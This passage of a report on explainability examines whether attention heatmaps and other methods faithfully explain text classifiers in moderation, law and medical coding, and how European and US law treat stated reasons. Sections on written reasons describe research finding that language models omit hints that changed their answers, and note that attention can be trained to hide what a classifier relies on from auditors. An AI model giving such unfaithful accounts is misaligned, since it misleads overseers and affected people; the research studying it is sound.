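Pruthi and colleagues used the same freedom to hide a model's reliance on gender words. Eilertsen and colleagues have better intentions, and their highlights will often be right because hate-speech classifiers and annotators frequently rely on the same words. Removing the highlighted words lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.417, which suggests that many of them mattered. The danger is greatest when a classifier relies on something annotators would never mark, such as a harmless mention of a religion. The penalty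 then trains the head to put its weight on other words, and the heatmap may hide the reliance an auditor needs to find.

One of their examples also shows that a better highlight can come with a wrong label. Annotators had labeled a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes as hate speech. Ordinary BERT spread its attention over neutral words and gave hate speech a probability of 7%. After the training, the head focused on the comparison and the probability rose to 39%. The classifier still chose "offensive", with 60%, so a moderator would see a convincing highlight next to the wrong label.

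On a Portuguese dataset, post-hoc methods scored much higher on comprehensiveness, which is the drop in confidence when the highlighted words are removed. The drop was 0.45 for trained attention. For another classifier built on the same language model, it was 0.85 with SHAP and 0.91 with LIME. Trained attention overlapped most with human rationales (0.72, compared with 0.66 for SHAP and 0.59 for LIME), so a platform that chose its highlighting method by agreement with people would have picked the one whose words had the least effect on the prediction.

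### When the type of text changes

A platform may test its highlights on one kind of text and then use them on another. Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, examined whether explanations remain faithful after such a change. They trained four transformers on IMDb film reviews and on Twitter posts labeled for hate speech, then masked the five tokens that SHAP and attention each ranked highest and measured the change in the model's confidence.

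For BERT, masking the tokens with the most attention changed confidence by 28.4% on reviews and 21.3% on posts. Masking the tokens ranked highest by SHAP changed it by 42.7% and 33.8%. For the other three transformers, masking by attention also had roughly two-thirds of the effect of masking by SHAP on both kinds of text.

SHAP's lead is less impressive because the test masks tokens, and SHAP also selects tokens by masking parts of the text and observing the output. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a classifier is given unfamiliar text, because Firmawan and Darnoto trained a separate classifier for each dataset and tested it on the same kind of text. The difference between reviews and posts could come from the datasets, the tasks or the classifiers.

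The hate-speech classifiers were also poor. Hate speech made up 5.8% of the posts, so a program that labelled every post "not hate" would be right 94.2% of the time. The four transformers were right only 85.1% to 91.3% of the time. We may learn little about better classifiers from explanations of ones like these.

Firmawan and Darnoto also report that attention explanations were less consistent across domains than SHAP explanations. They define consistency as the correlation between the attention and SHAP rankings, which gives one number for each classifier. But their results list separate numbers for attention and SHAP, so it is unclear what either number measures. A more informative experiment would apply one classifier to both kinds of text and compare how often its highlights fail the same erasure test. A hospital could do this with summaries from two of its departments.

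### Statutes and case facts

The most careful defense of attention in these applications comes from law. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that predicts which statutes are relevant to a case from a description of it. They tested it on Indian court cases, with 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code as categories, and on European Court of Human Rights cases, with ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights.

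Each statute has three attention heads, which compare the sentences of the case with the statute's text. The explanation is the sentence with the largest weight in each head, so it contains one to three sentences. Section 498A, for example, punishes cruelty to a wife by her husband or his relatives. In one case, the classifier highlighted a sentence about a man who harassed his wife for not bringing enough dowry.

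Pawar and colleagues side with Wiegreffe and Pinter in their dispute with Jain and Wallace. They claim that attention provides at least partial transparency and a useful explanation, though not necessarily the only possible one. Their classifier suits this claim better than most because it encodes each sentence separately, so a sentence's vector contains no information from other sentences. A lawyer can also compare a highlighted sentence with the statute and judge its relevance independently.

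Two tests of the claim counted how often the classifier changed its decision. The first removed the highlighted sentences to see whether the classifier dropped the statute. The second kept only those sentences to see whether it still predicted the statute.

| Cases | Average length (sentences) | Predictions tested | Statute dropped without the highlight | Statute kept with only the highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
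| Indian courts | 57 | 59,087 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 72 | 1,657 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

The highlighted sentences were usually enough for the prediction, which is good evidence that they partly explain it. They were necessary much less often, especially in the European cases. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the European case descriptions are long and repetitive, so other sentences can supply the same evidence. This may not matter to a lawyer looking for a passage to cite, but a lawyer who inferred from the highlight that the prediction depends on one disputed fact would usually be wrong.

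The 43% for Indian cases is high given that at most three sentences were removed. But without a comparison with removing random sentences, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from using attention to choose them. Some predictions may have been so close to the threshold that removing almost any sentence would have changed them. Case lengths also vary so much that many cases are probably far shorter than the average, and three sentences may be most of a short case.

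Pawar and colleagues also expect explanations to help users reject wrong predictions, because the highlighted sentences would make no sense as reasons. Users would often need to do this in the Indian cases, where only 45% of the predicted sections were correct, so about 32,000 of the 59,087 highlights accompanied a wrong prediction. But the researchers did not test whether people could spot these errors. The study's raters, all co-authors, rated only explanations that language models wrote for correct predictions.

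Similar statutes make such errors hard to spot. Section 341 punishes wrongful restraint and Section 342 wrongful confinement. A sentence about a person locked in a room would look like a good reason for either, and the highlight can't show why the classifier chose one over the other. Pawar and colleagues found 67 pairs of sections with very similar texts, and the classifier tended to do worse on sections that closely resembled several others.

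They also found that some case descriptions named the correct statutes, for example by saying that the police had registered an offense under Section 498A. A classifier could score well by copying these numbers, which would not be available for a new case. The researchers noticed the problem by reading a random selection of cases, and masked all numbers before training. Faithful highlights might also have revealed the shortcut, but only if someone had read enough of them and recognized that a highlighted sentence containing the answer was a problem.

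### Research prototypes and systems in use

All of these classifiers are research prototypes. Mullenbach and colleagues had hospital decision support in mind, and Pawar and colleagues suggest assistants for lawyers and tools for processing insurance claims. Eilertsen and colleagues note that Meta handles more than seven million hate-speech appeals a month, but they don't claim that Meta shows its moderators attention weights. None of the studies describes an institution that used attention highlights to justify real decisions, an outside audit that accepted or rejected them, or an incident in which a misleading highlight caused harm.

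Such cases may still exist. Papers that introduce a method rarely report how companies later use it, and an employer or hospital has little reason to publish the heatmaps behind its decisions. The studies can't show how common the practice is or how much harm it has done.

Pawar and colleagues note that their attention classifier can't handle new or amended statutes because it learns a fixed set. A law firm using it would have to retrain it whenever the law changed. The retrained system would differ from the prototype, and the figures of 43.0% and 70.9% might no longer apply.

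## What can replace attention as a justification

A hospital that stops presenting attention weights as reasons still has to give its coders some explanation of each classification. It could correct the weights, score the words another way, choose a classifier whose structure needs less explanation, or prompt a language model to write out reasons for its decision. Most of these options reduce accuracy or require more computation, and all of them leave part of the decision unexplained.

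### Repaired attention

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) tried to offset the encoder's mixing of words with task-scaling, which multiplies each term in the weighted average by a score for the word itself:

$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i\, h_i$$

The score $g_i$ does not depend on the word's neighbors, so "pseudoaneurysm" has the same score in every summary. In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each word in its vocabulary, multiplies the word's input vector by that number and adds up the entries of the result.

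Chrysostomou and Aletras trained classifiers with five encoders on five datasets, including the anemia summaries, and then deleted words from the texts. Accuracy mostly stayed the same, although one version of task-scaling lowered BERT's F1 score on film-review sentences from 0.91 to 0.85. The table gives averages for the simplest version of task-scaling with Yang and colleagues' form of attention.

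| Ranking | Decisions flipped by deleting the top word (ordinary / task-scaled) | Share of words deleted before a flip (ordinary / task-scaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% / 7.3% | 44% / 39% |
| Attention weight × gradient | 11.7% / 14.0% | 32% / 17% |

With task-scaling, the attention weight alone became slightly worse at finding one decisive word. This makes sense because the model now multiplies the weight by $g_i$, which a heatmap of the weights leaves out. Ranking positions by the product of the weight and its gradient includes $g_i$. In a two-category classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $g_i s_i$, where $s_i$ is the evidence at that position, so the product is $\alpha_i g_i s_i$, the position's whole contribution to the score. Task-scaling therefore mainly helps developers who are willing to show contributions instead of attention weights.

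Part of the gain may come from the classifiers rather than the ranking. On anemia summaries, decisions flipped after an average of 44 deletions with task-scaling and 220 without. But task-scaling usually reduced the number of deletions even for rankings that don't use attention. The new classifiers probably depend on fewer words, which makes any ranking look better. Depending on fewer words is still useful to a coder, who can check 44 words more easily than 220.

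A more recent approach leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a small network to interpret its attention weights. For each token, *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) takes the weights in BERT's last layer between that token and the special summary token BERT uses to make its prediction. This gives 24 weights per token, one in each direction for each of the twelve heads. The network uses them to estimate the probability that a human annotator would mark the token as evidence. Mihaila trained it on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third.

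The network agreed with annotators better than twelve established methods did on all three tasks. On hate speech, its F1 score was 0.47, compared with 0.40 for the best of the others and 0.36 for raw attention. It is also fast, at about 14 texts per second. But the comparison was not entirely fair, because Mihaila made the other methods mark 15 words per sentence on the task of spotting ungrammatical sentences. Several of them found every word the annotators had marked, but with a precision of only 22%, so they must have marked almost the whole sentence.

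More seriously, Mihaila never tests whether the marked words affect BERT's predictions. He regards agreement with people as the more principled standard for high-stakes uses, partly because erasure tests create unnatural texts. This is the wrong standard for an auditor, for the same reason it was wrong for the attention that Eilertsen and colleagues trained on human rationales.

### Gradients and perturbations, step by step

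Other methods ignore the attention weights and measure how the output changes when the input does. Gradient methods use very small changes, while perturbation methods remove whole words, so the two can disagree.

Suppose the score for the aneurysm code depends on two words. Let $p$ be the strength of "pseudoaneurysm" and $e$ the strength of "embolization", where 1 means the word's normal vector and 0 means a blank. The score is $S = pe^2 + 0.2p$, which is 1.2 for the full text.

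Integrated gradients, a gradient method, works as follows:

1. Start with both words blank and raise them to full strength together, so that both have strength $t$ at each point on the way.
2. At each point, calculate the gradient for each word. It is $t^2 + 0.2$ for "pseudoaneurysm" and $2t^2$ for "embolization".
3. Average each gradient over the whole path and multiply by the word's total change, which is 1. The results are 0.53 and 0.67.

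LIME, a perturbation method, takes a different route:

1. Make copies of the text with random words blanked out. With two words there are only four possible copies.
2. Run the classifier on each copy. The scores are 1.2 with both words, 0.2 with "pseudoaneurysm" alone, and 0 for the other two.
3. Fit a linear model to these scores. Its coefficients are 0.70 for "pseudoaneurysm" and 0.50 for "embolization". (LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, but here all four count equally.)

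Integrated gradients rank "embolization" first and LIME ranks "pseudoaneurysm" first, but neither ranking is a mistake. Integrated gradients depend on how the classifier treats half-strength words, which no real summary contains. LIME depends on copies of the summary in which the other word may already be missing. SHAP gives the same values as LIME here. Deleting only "pseudoaneurysm" lowers the score by 1.2, and deleting only "embolization" lowers it by 1.0.

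SHAP values and integrated gradients always add up to the change in the model's score from the baseline, while LIME's coefficients need not. However, the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that attributions with this guarantee can still fail to indicate how the model would respond if a feature changed.

Perturbation is also slow. In Mihaila's tests with BERT, LIME took over eight seconds per text and SHAP took about one second, so running LIME on 10,000 short texts would take almost a day. LLMs take even longer. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) report that a SHAP-based comparison of answers with explanations takes more than four minutes per example.

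One shortcut is to train a small network to predict the scores. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) calculated LIME or SHAP scores for about 400 sentences per category and trained a network to estimate them from BERT's word vectors. They report more than 92% agreement with the original methods and a ten-thousandfold reduction in computation. Removing the words the network ranked highest lowered accuracy by about as much as removing the words LIME or SHAP ranked highest. But a network trained on LIME's scores also reproduces LIME's errors, and a hospital would have to test the network again on its own kind of text.

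### When the methods disagree

Disagreement of this kind is common in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One described a loan denial where one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and another counted it as a reason against.

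Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

In the two-word example, it is 0 for $k = 1$ and 1 for $k = 2$, so it can be high despite disagreement about the most important word. Krishna and colleagues found frequent disagreement among six methods on four datasets.

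They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or didn't know how to decide. This is a particular danger in audits, where an employer could run six methods on a hiring classifier and submit the explanation that doesn't highlight "she".

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This would spare practitioners from having to choose between conflicting explanations. However, two methods can agree and both miss what an auditor is looking for, and a developer could use the same setting to make a problem harder to see. It seems better to follow Bilodeau and colleagues' advice and decide exactly what question the explanation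 should answer before choosing a method.

### Models that select a passage and then predict

A rationale model changes the classifier instead of explaining it afterwards. Lei and colleagues introduced the design in 2016. A selector reads the whole text and sets $z_t$ to 1 for each word it keeps and 0 for each word it drops. The second part, the predictor, receives only

$$\tilde{x}_t = z_t\, x_t + (1 - z_t)\cdot \text{blank}.$$

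*Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) sets out the training objective, which amounts to minimizing

$$-\log P(y \mid \tilde{x}) + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second keeps the selection short, and the third favors unbroken passages over scattered words.

If two summaries have the same selected words in the same places, $\tilde{x}$ is identical for both, and so is the prediction. An attention heatmap provides no such guarantee. But the guarantee holds only while the selection stays the same. Changing "she" to "he" in an unselected sentence can't affect the predictor directly, but it may lead the selector to choose a different sentence and so change the prediction.

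A selector can also classify the text itself and pass the answer to the predictor through its selection. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a selector that picks the first word of a review if it judges the review positive and the first two words if it judges it negative. The predictor then only has to count the words. Its prediction depends only on the selected text, but that text doesn't show why the review is positive or negative.

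Suppose the selector in a hospital's coding system predicts the aneurysm code from the surgeon's name, then chooses the phrase "pseudoaneurysm coil embolization" because the predictor will respond to it. The coder sees a sensible phrase that the predictor did use, but the selector might have chosen another passage without the surgeon's name. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls this a hidden "predict-select-predict" chain and argues that developers cannot rule it out because they do not control how the selector chooses.

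Training the selector and predictor separately reduces the training pressure on the selector to encode answers in its selections. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) compares two designs. HardKuma trains the selector and predictor together, so the selector can learn which signals the predictor will recognize. FRESH ranks words with a feature-attribution method applied to one classifier, extracts the top words or the best passage, and trains a second classifier on the extracts. The first classifier isn't trained to influence the second, but it processes the whole text, so its prediction may still affect what is extracted. FRESH also has the weaknesses of whatever method ranks the words. DeYoung and colleagues also describe selectors trained on human rationales, which makes strange selections less likely but doesn't show why the selector chose a particular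 passage.

*This Reads Like That* (2023) describes an alternative that Jacovi and Goldberg call predict-select-verify. The model first classifies the full text, then adds words to the rationale until the rationale alone produces the same prediction. The method is therefore explicit that the rationale was not selected before the prediction. The rationale is enough to produce the prediction, but the model may also have used other parts of the text.

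### Models built to be interpretable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that explaining opaque models is the wrong approach. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and number of prior convictions. She concluded that high-stakes decisions should use a model people can follow whenever one performs about as well as an opaque one.

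The first part of her argument applies the argument from noise to every method that approximates a model from outside, so it is also weaker when someone has measured the error rate. The second part is harder to apply to text, because a word's meaning depends heavily on the words around it.

Chrysostomou and Aletras's results suggest how much performance a classifier loses by ignoring context. With ordinary attention, a word-level encoder had an F1 score of 0.76 on film-review sentences, compared with 0.90 to 0.91 for BERT. On news topics the difference was only about 0.02. On anemia summaries the word-level encoder (0.87) was close to the best recurrent one (0.89) and ahead of BERT, which could process only the first part of each summary. For diagnosis codes, the logistic regression in Mullenbach and colleagues' study had half the F1 score of the attention model. Rudin's claim therefore seems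 to hold for some text classifiers and fail for others. A developer can check whether it holds for a particular task with little effort by training the simple model first.

B-cos language models are an attempt to keep BERT's accuracy while making its calculation easier to summarize. A unit in an ordinary network multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a constant called a bias. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) remove the bias and replace the multiplication with

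$$\hat{w}^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. The cosine measures how closely the input lines up with the weights, and $B$ is a setting slightly above 1. Take two inputs of length 1 with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1. An ordinary unit with weights of length 1 gives outputs in the ratio 9 to 1. With $B = 1.5$, the ratio becomes 27 to 1. To produce a strong output, training has to line the weights up with patterns that matter for the task.

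If the network has no bias terms, its calculation for a given text reduces to a single matrix multiplication, $W(x)\,x$. The score is then the exact sum of one signed contribution from each token.

These contributions are exact, but they hold only for the text as written. The matrix depends on the text, so deleting a word changes the contributions of all the others, as in the three-word review. The contributions also don't show how the network computed the matrix.

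Wang and colleagues measured comprehensiveness in both kinds of BERT. The table gives averages over highlights of different sizes, multiplied by 100.

| Explanation | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in ordinary BERT | 24.4 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Best of five other methods in ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| B-cos contributions in B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 74.2 | 59.7 |

These rows compare different models as well as different explanations, so a fairer test keeps the model fixed. In B-cos BERT on HateXplain, multiplying inputs by their gradients scored 44.9, and the built-in explanation was almost 15 points better.

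Another test used joined texts from different categories and measured how much of the positive attribution for each category fell on the text from that category. Attention scored exactly 50% on every dataset, because its weights are the same whichever category is being explained. B-cos scored between 70% and 88%, although one Shapley-based method did slightly better on IMDB.

The method lowered accuracy on IMDB by 3.1 percentage points, from 94.1% to 91.0%, which means about 50% more errors. Wang and colleagues describe the loss on the other two datasets as about 1%, but another of their tables shows a loss of 2.1 points on HateXplain. Training took fewer steps than for ordinary BERT. A hospital would still have to replace its classifier, because the method explains only models converted in this way.

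B-cos models can also depend more heavily on misleading patterns. In HateXplain, 49% of test posts containing the word "black" were toxic. Ordinary BERT labeled 53% of them toxic, and the B-cos model labeled 57% at $B = 1.5$ and 74% at $B = 2.5$. Wang and colleagues argue that faithful explanations make such patterns easier to find and correct, but leave doing so to future work. The B-cos model would be easier to audit, but it overpredicts toxicity in these posts more than BERT does.

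### Reasons written by a language model

Institutions increasingly use language models as classifiers and can ask them for reasons in plain English, which people can then dispute. If a model writes that code 442.84 applies because the patient had a pseudoaneurysm treated with coils, a coder can check both the fact and the inference. These checks don't show whether the model actually assigned the code for that reason.

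Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking it a question normally, then again with a hint such as "I think the answer is (A)". If the answer changes to (A), the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that even reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often leave out hints that changed their answers. A hiring classifier could similarly write a page about an applicant's qualifications when the applicant's sex had decided the outcome.

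Such omissions prove that an account is incomplete, but the test can't show that an account is complete, because a model that mentions the hint may still leave out something else.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests that cut a model's reasoning short, insert a mistake into it or reword it. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is gone, the model probably didn't need that reasoning to reach it. Researchers can also look for contradictions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) mentions models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and change their argument to support it.

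Reasoning models do better than others on these tests. *Lie to Me* cites a study in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. But that study used only one set of exam questions and one kind of cue, a hint about the answer someone wanted, and all three models are well behind those of late 2026. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found reasoning models more faithful, though not completely. Faithfulness varies with the task as well as the model, so a good result on exam questions may not carry over to discharge summaries.

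Researchers have begun training models to explain their predictions more faithfully. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) blanked out each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected the model's prediction. They then trained two versions of Tulu-2, an older open model, to name that word when asked for the most important one. They counted an explanation as faithful if blanking out the named word changed the prediction.

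For the sentiment of social media posts, the share of faithful explanations rose from 12% to 30% in the smaller model and from 14% to 26% in the larger one. These figures look poor partly because the test is strict. No one-word explanation can pass when several words support a category. Even the most influential word, found by trying every word, changed the prediction in only 34% of sampled training examples for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one.

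Training the larger model on sentiment also made its explanations more faithful on two tasks it had not practiced, by 7 and 4 percentage points. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but in their results, training models to name the important word lowered accuracy on news topics from 75% to 53% in the smaller model and from 82% to 60% in the larger one. A hospital could not accept such a loss in exchange for better explanations.

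For multiple-choice questions, Admoni and colleagues scored how much every word influenced a model's answer and how much it influenced the explanation, then correlated the two rankings. They then generated five explanations per question and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest. With LIME scores, the average correlation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

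The gains mostly disappeared when Admoni and colleagues trained with LIME and tested with integrated gradients, or the reverse. The two methods picked the same best explanation only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance with five options. This suggests that the methods were measuring nearly unrelated things, although Admoni and colleagues call it moderate agreement.

An explanation can also be false when the correlation is high. Suppose the surgeon's name in a summary decided the code, and the model then generated the explanation "The surgeon's name played no part." The显explanation and the code would both depend heavily on the name, but the explanation would be false.

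### The alternatives compared

The table includes a direct test, changing a word and rerunning the classifier, because most of the other methods need such a test to support claims based on them.

| Method | Claim | How to check it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-scaled attention | Weight × gradient shows which words the decision depends on | Delete top-ranked words and count decision flips | Weights alone remain unreliable, and the encoder still mixes words |
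| Learned attribution | Marks the words people would give as evidence | Compare with human annotations | May hide a reason that no annotator would mark |
| Integrated gradients | Contributions add up to the change in score from a baseline | Compare the total, then delete or replace words | Depends on the baseline and on unreal, half-strength words |
| LIME and SHAP | Show the average effect of removing words in many combinations | Run the classifier on new altered texts | Slow, and may rank words differently from other methods |
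| Rationale model | The predictor uses only the selected text | Inspect the design, then change unselected words and rerun the whole system | The selector may decide first and encode its answer |
| Word-level linear model | Each word's coefficient is its exact effect on the score | Read the coefficients | Can lose much accuracy where context matters |
| B-cos model | Contributions add up exactly to the score | Verify the sum, then mask words | Contributions differ from deletion effects, and reliance on misleading patterns can grow |
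| Written reasons | State why the model chose the category | Insert cues, alter the reasoning or edit the text | Can omit what changed the answer and still persuade |
| Direct test | Shows whether this change alters this decision | Repeat with other wordings | Misses repeated evidence and anything the tester did not think to change |

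## Deciding whether to deploy when attention is the stated reason

An institution that doubts its heatmaps still has several options. A hospital could run its classifier without showing heatmaps, or show them to its coders but not give them to patients as the reason for a code. The law partly determines how accurate a stated reason has to be.

### What European law requires

The main duties in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, access to essential services and the administration of justice (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). A hiring classifier would normally fall under this list, but one that only assigns billing codes might not.

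Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must be complete, correct and clear. The article does not mention heatmaps, so readers must infer how it applies to them. Instructions claiming that the shaded words caused the decision would be incorrect if those words often had not caused it, but they could correctly state that the classifier gave those words large attention weights. A system with unfaithful heatmaps could therefore comply, as long as deployers had another way to interpret its output.

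*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too readily. An unfaithful highlight makes correct interpretation harder, so it presumably can't count toward meeting that requirement. A warning about over-reliance might satisfy the awareness requirement even if a persuasive heatmap next to it encouraged over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for focusing on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias.

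*Article 86*, also in the European Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a listed system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

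An employer could explain the system's role without highlights, for example by telling an applicant that the classifier ranked all the applications and a recruiter read only the top 50. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. A heatmap that shades the wrong words hardly seems meaningful, but the article sets no explicit accuracy test. BEUC, a European consumer organization, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively, which an unfaithful highlight would not do.

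These duties do not all apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer that redesigns an old hiring classifier could therefore bring it under the Act.

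It is less clear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The article is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone, so it appears to have applied since the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides a right to an explanation of decisions made without human involvement. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting" and showed her a score that suggested very good credit, although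 the actual assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. Like a heatmap, the information about equal weights didn't show whether any item counted for or against her.

The CJEU held that people in her position may demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, mainly because nobody can contest a decision effectively without understanding what led to it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Court suggested that telling the person how far a change in the data would have altered the result might be enough.

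The judgment is about credit profiles and doesn't mention attention, but it seems safe to infer that a highlight on words the classifier did not rely on cannot describe principles "actually applied". A printout of every attention weight would probably fail too, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. The Court's suggestion is much closer to a direct test, in which the institution changes a word or passage and reruns the classifier.

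A company can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The law could still change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported that separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

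In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that refuse credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants how to obtain them. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that relied on the age of an applicant's car must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

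Suppose a classifier's decision on a shop owner's loan application depends on the name of a supplier, but the attention heatmap highlights "seasonal income". A notice that gave seasonal income as the reason would be convincing but wrong. On a plain reading of the commentary, that notice would break the rule, and so would one that left out the supplier's name because it looked irrelevant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had applied these requirements to complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which explained that complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The CFPB's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that on 12 May 2025 it withdrew the circular and 66 other documents, including a 2023 circular on the proper use of its sample refusal forms.

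Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the statute or the regulation, so lenders still owe applicants accurate reasons. The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" (quoted in the Maine Credit Union League's *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*), but said that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. A lender that gives false reasons therefore risks a lawsuit, even if the regulator is less likely to act.

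### Five separate decisions

Institutions often treat deployment as a single decision, but the classifier and its highlights have different uses, and each needs its own evidence.

| Decision | Main evidence needed | Possible without faithful highlights? |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the classifier | Error rates on the institution's own documents, compared with current practice | Yes |
| Automate decisions without review | Low error rates for every category automated, and a working appeal process | Yes, if required explanations come from another method |
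| Show highlights to reviewers | A trial comparing real, random and no highlights | Yes, as a reading aid |
| Give highlights to affected people as reasons | A test on the person's own document | No |
| Rely on highlights in an audit | Measured error rates, for low weights as well as high ones | No |

The first decision depends on what would happen without the classifier, so a hospital should compare it with its current coders on the same summaries. A heatmap does not help with this comparison. The hospital should count false codes and missed codes separately, because false codes may lead to overbilling and missed codes to lost payments.

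Automation needs stronger evidence because no reviewer will catch the errors. A hospital could automate only the codes with very low measured error rates and leave the rest to its coders. It would also need to check a random sample of the automated codes regularly, since patients may never see a wrong code and so may not complain about it.

For decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, the GDPR permits full automation only when a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Adding a nominal reviewer may not avoid these limits. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

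Highlights can be useful to reviewers even if they don't faithfully show why the classifier chose a code. They should be labeled "possibly relevant passages" rather than "reasons for this code", because a coder can check relevance by reading the document but can't check the classifier's reasons. The hospital should also test the display on its own coders, since studies of other groups found that highlights often made people more likely to accept wrong outputs. Including random highlights in the trial would show whether any benefit comes from the choice of words or from the shading itself.

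People affected by a decision need more than an attention heatmap, because they may base an appeal on the stated reason. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant and sends a heatmap highlighting a two-year employment gap. The applicant spends a week proving that the dates are wrong, but the classifier had responded to the name of a previous employer, so the corrected application fails too. Before sending the heatmap, the employer could have removed the gap, rerun the classifier and seen that it still rejected the application.

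"Without the gap, we would have shortlisted you" is a reason the applicant can use, if it is true. It is only part of the explanation, because other changes might also have led to a different result. If a recruiter made the final decision, the employer also has to word the reason carefully, since the test shows only what the classifier would have done.

In an audit, a high attention weight on a forbidden word is a good reason to test directly whether the classifier relies on that word. A low weight doesn't show that the company's classifier ignores the word, because developers can train attention weights to hide what a classifier relies on.

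### Testing the highlights

An institution that wants to present highlights as reasons can test them as follows. The example is a hospital that shows its coders a 14-word passage for each code.

1. State the claim. The hospital might claim that the passage raised the code's probability more than nearly any other passage of the same length. The claim that the classifier would have withheld the code without the passage is stronger and needs a different test, which counts decision flips.
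2. Choose the intervention. Deleting the passage and replacing it with words from another summary can give different results, so the hospital can do both and pass a highlight only if it succeeds both times.
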